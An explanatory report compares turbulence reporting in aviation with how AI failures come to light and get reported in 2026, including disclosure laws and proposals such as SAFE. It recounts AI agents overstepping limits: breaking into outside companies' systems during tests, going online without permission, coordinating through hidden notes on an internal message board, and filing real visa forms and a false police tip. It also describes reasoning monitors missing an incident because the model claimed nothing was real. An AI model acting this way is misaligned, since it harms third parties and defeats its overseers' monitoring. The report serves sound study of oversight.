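The past frequency of turbulence may be a poor guide to its future frequency. Lee, Williams and Frame reported in *Nature* in 2019 that vertical wind shear in the North Atlantic jet stream had increased by 15%. If stability stayed the same, that would lower the Richardson number by about 24%, enough to bring a layer at 0.33 down to the threshold of 0.25.

The average increase of 15% is in the conditions for turbulence, not in turbulence itself. It does not show how much more often thin layers of air will reach the threshold at which they break, and stability may change too. Airlines began measuring turbulence automatically only in 1997, and the early readings are hard to compare with later ones because a growing number of aircraft take them.

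Projections of turbulence vary widely. Williams and Joshi calculated a range of turbulence indices from a climate model with twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. Most implied that moderate or worse turbulence over the North Atlantic in winter would become 40% to 170% more common. All the indices used the same simulated winds, so the spread comes from the different ways they infer turbulence from those winds.

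The flat US accident rate is consistent with these findings. Clear air turbulence caused only 29% of the accidents in the NTSB study, and much US flying is far from the North Atlantic. The air may also have become rougher while better forecasts and reports kept the accident rate level, but nobody has separated the two effects.

Forecasts calculated from current winds should adapt fairly well, because stronger shear will still lower the Richardson number. The parts of the system that rely on past frequencies are more likely to go out of date. Sharman and colleagues' estimate that rough air fills at most 1% of the upper sky came from measurements more than 20 years old. A rule about when attendants should sit down could also become outdated if airlines base it on the altitudes of past accidents.

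## Which AI failures can developers not observe, and how do they come to light?

Developers can miss a model's failures when they have no access to the place where it is running, when nobody reads the record of what it did, or when people read the record but don't realise that anything went wrong. The first two cases are examples of unobserved deployment, which is any use of a model that its developer cannot or does not inspect.

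The best-documented recent cases involve AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, often for hours without supervision. In 2026, agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during training and tests. Unlike an airline crew hit by severe turbulence, several of the affected organisations noticed nothing until a developer searched its old records and told them.

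### Models that run out of the developer's sight

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending anything back to the developer. Small models that run on a phone or laptop can also be used this way. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain because developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents.

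It is hard to say how much use this covers. Downloads are a poor guide, since one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. These figures indicate how widespread agents are, but they don't measure how many agents developers cannot observe, because an agent on someone's laptop may still send every request to a model on the developer's servers.

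According to the same article, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would probably learn about it from the victims or the news.

Developers can also be unable to see failures in models that they host themselves. Some business customers require the developer to delete their data immediately or never store it. A hospital has good reasons to ask for this, but if a model then leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, only the hospital has the evidence.

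Developers also cannot see what happens when outside evaluators test their models, and these tests are risky because they often run without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Cai writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions. In this case, the evaluator was watching and chose to report what it saw.

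### Records that nobody reads

Anthropic had records of its own models breaking into computers for months before anyone there knew about the break-ins. They happened during tests in which Anthropic asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said everything was simulated and there was no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The machines were online, and Claude attacked the real organisations it reached.

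Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. On 23 July the company began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three. In the most serious one, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not detected anything.

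The failures were evidently not hard to find once somebody looked. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

The first search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

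People could not have reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts by hand. Someone who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years, and a minute is far too short, since the runs that led to the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Developers therefore have to use software to choose which records to examine, and their findings depend on what it searches for.

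How often the failures appear to occur also depends on which records are counted. Six of the first 141,006 runs were involved in an incident, about 1 in 23,500. In the wider search, the figure was seven in 481 million transcripts, about 1 in 69 million, but many of those came from tasks unrelated to hacking. Neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use. The second search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but one Claude model reviewing another may share its blind spots.

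Customers' conversations raise privacy problems that test records mostly do not. In 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio, which lets analysts study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. Clio works roughly like this:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
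4. Analysts see only the groups that contain enough conversations from enough different people.

This kind of analysis can show what people use a model for and how often, which is useful because failure reports don't show how many uses went well. It can also expose coordinated misuse, such as many accounts producing the same sort of spam.

The tool is much weaker at finding wrong answers. A description such as "The user asked for a drug dose and received one" fits the conversation whether the dose was right or wrong. The minimum group size, which protects privacy, can also hide rare failures. If a failure happens in 1 conversation in 100,000 and an analyst examines a million, there should be about ten cases. If those cases are spread over ten subjects, they will probably never form a group. The tool also cannot analyse conversations that the developer never receives.

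### Warnings that people saw and misread

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. The agents were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access, but they had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software library.

The dates in the following table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

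| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the library |
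| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it twice. OpenAI now says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Reports of icing near Nashville in 2014 similarly failed to reach the people who needed them.

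Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system but said it did not know which model was involved. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI's own dates support at least part of this, since its alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

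Outside investigators later established how large the episode was. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. For the investigation, two METR staff and one person from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

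The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI also found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. It could have counted the unsolved tasks before the incident, but it would have needed to know that the number mattered.

Anthropic at first misjudged its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had decided that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written.

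One experiment supports the new view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to judge the systems real than Mythos 5 had been during the test.

The same written reasoning also misled some of the new monitoring tools that Anthropic ran on the old records. The tools that read a model's reasoning caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's statements that nothing was real as true. Other safeguards would have done better, including one that would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth. There are too few cases to calculate a reliable detection rate, and developers chose or built these tools after learning what to look for.

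Matias and Zhang also argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The Anthropic cases don't clearly support this, because the company found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done.

Some AI failures look normal to the people who receive the output. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department's real website. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, says that the forms were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments had failed to load. An incomplete visa form does little to suggest a malfunctioning AI model, because people presumably submit them often.

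One visa application dated from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The May application evidently did not lead anyone to prevent the rest. The State Department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), quoting a New York Times report, notes that Anthropic's agents also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. An officer reading the tip would have had even less reason to suspect that it came from an AI.

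### Who noticed first, and whom they told

The visa forms and the tip became public in October, about five months after the first application, and the White House responded by demanding that companies report such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). The other main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who noticed first | Time before the developer knew | Whom the developer told | What came out later |
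|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days | Hugging Face the same day, the public a day later | About 700 agents had taken part |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a search of old records | Up to 54 days | The Australian agency, at least 29 days later | The agency confirmed the weakness in its system |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, in a search of old records | Up to about 7 months | Irregular and two of the three organisations first, and the public 6 days after finding the first three | A fourth incident, and a harsher judgement of the models |
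| Gemini and three companies | Irregular, which told Google | About 2 months | The public, about 7 weeks later | Four developers had the same problem |

The Medicare case had the longest gap between a developer's discovery and its first warning to the organisation affected. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a search that covered billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, on 10 September.

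The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, about three months after the break-in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

Australia had no equivalent of the urgent code on a pilot report, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), the company also admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until its investigation was finished.

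A developer may also know about a failure and tell nobody outside the company. Nolan (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Better monitoring would not have helped the public here, because people at the company already knew.

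Outsiders can sometimes find failures without a developer's records. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched data from a Portuguese web archive and another public website for traces of agents. They found two failed hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and the other against Canada's national library and archive. Agents had also aggressively probed many other US government sites, but the researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

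This resembles trying to estimate turbulence from signals that aircraft already broadcast. Researchers don't need the developer's permission, but they see only what passes through those websites. They may also have trouble telling whose agent they saw.

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers and through disclosures by AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, not through mandatory reporting laws.

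### One disclosure that led to others

Anthropic says that OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face prompted its review, which began two days later. The review was useful because Anthropic's problem was different from the one OpenAI had described. OpenAI's agents had got around the barriers between them and the internet, whereas Claude had used a connection that was open by mistake. A search for only the failure that OpenAI reported could have missed this.

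Other developers then seem to have learned of the problem through Anthropic's search. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told the relevant developers in late July. If both accounts are right, Irregular's warning to Google probably followed from Anthropic's findings, which followed from OpenAI's disclosure. This is an inference, because none of the companies has described the whole chain.

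The public learned much more slowly. Irregular confirmed that break-ins involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of the same issue, but the four companies announced them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. (OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.) Google had learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and it decided that it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that Google disclosed the hacks only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

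Because the announcements were spread out, it looked as if four companies had separately lost control of their models. Constantin argues that the announcements mainly showed a problem at one supplier. This is a fair correction, but it would be wrong to blame only the supplier, since Anthropic later concluded that its models had also behaved badly.

Constantin also dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic itself dates one to January and another to April. The January incident suggests that some of Irregular's tests had an open connection for about six months before anyone realised. If any of the four developers had read the right records in January and warned Irregular, the later break-ins might not have happened. Turbulence reports help in the same way, since the first crew to hit rough air can warn the crews behind it.

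OpenAI also searched its own records. It found the Medicare incident about eight weeks after the agent entered the portal, in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack.

### Failures in everyday use

Nearly all of these cases come from training or testing, partly because developers keep the records of their own tests and can search them without asking a customer. Developers also often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and in some tests they tell it to hack something. Anthropic thinks its incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where people are not instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running.

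Like voluntary pilot reports, the known cases include only what somebody found and made public, so they cannot show how common hidden failures are. The number of known cases rose sharply after July 2026, but developers had also begun to search much harder, and an incident from January could be counted in August. Break-ins are probably overrepresented because they leave traces on other people's computers. A mistaken summary of a contract or a medical record leaves no such trace, and the person who relies on it may never check it.

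A case at Meta in March 2026 is closer to everyday use. Landymore's *Panic Stations* describes how an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to help with a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. After a mixture of AI error and miscommunication, sensitive user data became visible to unauthorised people. Meta treated this as a critical security incident and wrote a report. If the agent's answer had been just as wrong but had exposed no data, Meta might not have investigated it.

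## Who must report AI failures today, and what has been borrowed from aviation?

As of early December 2026, a few laws require AI developers to report serious failures of their models. None of the year's break-ins clearly met the criteria in the American laws, and lawyers disagree about whether they met those in the European law, so the companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. An industry proposal to improve reporting is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers. ASRS is good at helping people learn from mistakes, but unlike a pilot report of turbulence, it does not warn the next aircraft.

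### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | State officials, then the public through anonymised yearly summaries |
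| New York's RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | State officials |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | EU officials, with no routine sharing of lessons among developers |
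| US federal process (under design) | AI developers | Breaches, hacks and other incidents, with exact terms undecided | "Immediately", according to the White House | Federal officials | Undecided |

All five put the duty on the companies that develop models, not on the hospitals, law firms and other deployers that use them. China's rule, in place since 2023, has a different purpose. It requires companies to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to complain.

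The federal process grew out of the visa forms that Anthropic's agents sent to the State Department. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout.

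*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to flag incidents. On 12 November its members discussed national standards for these reports, but according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), they did not adopt a rule or any new legal protection. Congress has also been considering the FRONTIER bill, which would require incident reports and independent audits and override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If Congress does not pass it before newly elected members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

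### Why the break-ins fell below the thresholds

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require that harm has already happened:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

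The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing or injuring anyone, and GovAI notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. Anthropic's incidents don't fit the fourth category well either, since the company found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions. New York and Illinois will give developers less time to report, but the shorter deadlines will apply only to incidents that the laws cover.

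A threshold like this would leave turbulence forecasters with too few cases to work with. If they had heard only about flights that ended in an official accident, they would have had 111 American cases from 2009 to 2018, whereas the developers of Graphical Turbulence Guidance tested one year of forecasts against almost 50,000 pilot reports.

The EU defines a serious incident somewhat more broadly, as one that leads to death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or seriously harms property. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside this definition too. The Commission has issued guidance that cybersecurity breaches count, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway, so nobody has yet had to settle whether it was obliged to.

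Deadlines also don't help with failures that a developer hasn't noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's deadlines start at discovery, so even the 24-hour deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay.

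The broadest American definition comes from voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies published in October. It covers what the administration calls a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

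Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much like a control incident, and most of the year's break-ins probably do too. Under the guidance, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Unlike the state laws, the guidance has no legal force, but almost nothing has met the definition in those laws.

Even the federal definition would exclude many everyday failures. A model that leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary has done its task badly but has not overstepped any limit, so the omission is not a control incident. If the patient died, the case might count as a serious incident in the EU, but the developer might never find out, and none of the rules in the table requires the hospital to report it.

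### The European Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But in early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

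The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests, so it is unclear whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had contested the Act's reach in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Nearly all the known cases of 2026 come from training or testing, so a broad reading of the exemption would put them outside the Act.

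### Proposals to widen the rules

In September, Zaheed Kara made seven recommendations in a brief for GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Most correspond to something that went wrong in 2026. GovAI itself gives Hugging Face as an example, and the other matches below are only illustrations.

| GovAI's recommendation | A case from 2026 that it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw agents going online without permission about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack |
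| Include training, testing and internal use | Nearly all the known break-ins |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which had agreed to let them in |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic found its January incident in old transcripts |
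| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | Google knew of three hacks for about seven weeks before it told the public |
| Make developers plan and complete fixes, and share the lessons across the industry | Four developers had the same problem with one supplier's tests |

The second recommendation would probably have the largest effect, because it would settle the argument that the research exemption has caused in Europe. The first would bring in far more reports, including many trivial ones, and regulators would need enough staff to read them.

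New York's law applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train. But a small model can do serious damage if someone gives it the right tools and leaves it unsupervised, and the computer worm demonstrated in Toronto ran on models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang argue that regulators should instead look at how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want to extend reporting to the whole supply chain, which would include the deployers whom current laws leave out.

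Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so the state should make reports easy to file and set strong standards for handling conflicts of interest. The effort of reporting has been a problem in aviation too, where some pilots gave up on filing reports because of the "20 questions". Matias and Zhang add that disclosures will be unreliable until there are common standards for describing AI incidents. Turbulence researchers have a milder version of this problem, since one organisation may classify turbulence as light when another would call it moderate.

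Other industries already collect reports from many kinds of people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Pesticide reports come through farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because the harm can appear far from the factory.

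Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had filed.

Reporting of AI failures is unlikely to get near 91% soon, because a plausible wrong answer leaves no trace like the dent or smear that a mechanic can often find after a bird strike. But the study suggests that several overlapping reporting channels can work if someone combines the results.

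### What the voluntary channels can collect

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors decide which submissions to publish. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incident Monitor in 2023. Its software searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them, so it can cover many countries without waiting for reports.

Both are useful for learning what sorts of harm have become public, but much less useful for explaining the causes, because outsiders and journalists seldom have the developer's records. Wei and Heim also found that such databases lack industry support, and that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database came from civil society groups. Like pilot reports, the databases leave out most cases where nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often a model fails.

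Researchers who find a weakness before it has hurt anyone have separate reporting channels, which work poorly. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw may affect several. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would send each report to everyone concerned. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a newer channel built because even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and because a report sent to one developer doesn't automatically reach others.

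The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed voluntary scheme that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies drafted the proposal. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments. The foundation named the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example to learn from. More than 100 companies and other organisations belong to the alliance behind SAFE, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

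Under the draft, members would have to act by these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on the fixes | 90 days |

Members would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts and records of what the agents did. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore have to report what a model did even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This rule would cover Anthropic's incidents almost exactly.

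These deadlines are strict by the standards of 2026. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so a first report to SAFE would have been due by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. But SAFE would bind only its members, and it was still a request for comments in September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. It also concentrates on security incidents, so a faulty summary at a hospital might fall outside its scope.

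### How NASA's system works

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example of an ASRS report. While Accascina was flying in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear of a block of restricted airspace. Accascina thought the flight was cleared to enter. The aircraft clipped a corner of the airspace, and nothing else happened.

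A report like this goes through the system in four steps:

1. The pilot writes to NASA, describing what happened and admitting any mistakes. NASA cannot punish anyone, whereas the FAA can.
2. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter. It sends back the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, and keeps no copy, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*.
3. Analysts look for hazards that recur. NASA puts the anonymised reports in a public database and publishes lessons from them in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*.
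4. If the FAA discovers the violation by other means, the pilot can show that NASA received a report. The FAA then waives the fine, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days.

The protection has limits. It does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

SAFE borrows only confidentiality and published lessons from aviation. Reports would go to the alliance, with governments as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation says that no single vendor would control the findings, but companies that make or sell AI would still have a large say in running the system. The draft also offers no protection from penalties, which a private alliance could not grant on its own. Accascina wants a commitment that reports will stay confidential and lessons will be public by default, and that the company involved can correct errors but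 not decide alone what is safe to publish.

The United States would need an equivalent of NASA. The October guidance invites companies to share incidents with NIST and two security agencies. NIST is not a regulator, which counts in its favour. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at an AI safety centre in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. A company might hesitate to report a mistake to an agency if it suspected that the White House would see the report first.

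### Months and minutes

A pilot report of turbulence serves a different purpose from an ASRS report:

| | ASRS report | Pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A safety problem, often the reporter's own mistake | Weather that the aircraft has met |
| Goes to | NASA | Controllers, forecasters and other pilots |
| Use | Finding patterns over months or years | Helping other crews within minutes or hours |
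| Details of the flight | NASA removes those that identify the reporter | Place, time, altitude and aircraft type are essential |
| Legal risk | Often some, hence the limited immunity | Usually none |

Accascina's report could help somebody rewrite a confusing radio phrase, but it would not have helped a pilot approaching the same airspace five minutes later. NASA's analysts can alert the authorities sooner if a report describes a continuing hazard, but even then they don't warn the next crew directly.

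Removing identifying details makes an ASRS report safer to file and takes away little of its value, because the lesson about a confusing phrase doesn't depend on who misheard it. But a turbulence report would be useless without a place or a time. AI warnings may also need specific details. Other deployers would want to know the model's version and tools, and the kind of task, to judge whether they are at risk, and those details could easily identify the company.

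SAFE's draft contains some fast steps, but the first organisations to be told would be those the failure has already affected. A pilot report is mainly for crews who have not yet reached the rough air. The closest equivalent is the 72-hour notice to customers, if it includes customers who have had no trouble so far.

Not all AI warnings need to arrive within minutes. A patch of clear air turbulence is usually gone within a day, so a report after four business days would be useless. Irregular's tests seem to have had an open internet connection for about six months, so a warning that took four business days would still have given other developers nearly all of that time to close it. But an agent that is currently attacking other companies' computers requires a warning much more like the urgent pilot report.

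The other big difference is blame. Nobody causes clear air turbulence, so a pilot who reports it usually admits no fault. An AI developer has stronger reasons to stay silent because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A deployer may also have to admit that its staff relied on an answer nobody had checked.

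### Should the law protect companies that report?

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both teach safety lessons and hold companies responsible. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase had already proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

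Another way to encourage candour would be a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some of the consequences of what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours to overcome developers' reluctance, along with penalties for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately. An American precedent, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats. As of mid-November, that law was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

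One objection to a safe harbour is that it shields companies that have done harm. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's break-ins. Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft on radar without waiting for a report, while the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until companies chose to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point, and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where there is none now.

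The point about radar is the more serious of the two. ASRS works partly because pilots who break a rule may well get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a fine of $1 million for a failure and that the bad publicity would cost it another $200,000. A safe harbour cancels the fine for companies that report, so reporting costs $200,000. A company that says nothing pays $1.2 million if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. If *q* is the chance of being found out, silence costs on average

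*q* × $1.2 million

and reporting is cheaper only if *q* is greater than 1 in 6. For a break-in that leaves traces on another company's computers, it may well be. For a failure in a deployment that nobody inspects, *q* could be close to zero, and a company that cared only about cost would keep quiet despite the safe harbour. Legal protection therefore needs some independent means of discovery to go with it, such as inspections, reports from deployers or searches of public websites.

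The argument about immunity also matters less if lawmakers copy the limits in ASRS. A ten-day reporting deadline would have excluded Google, which waited about seven weeks, and OpenAI in the Medicare case. An exclusion for accidents would probably have ruled out the Hugging Face attack too. Lawmakers could also waive a regulator's fine and still let victims sue. In late May, when there was still time to prevent the attack, such a safe harbour would have covered a prompt report that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes and going online without permission.

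## Can developers forecast where deployed AI will fail?

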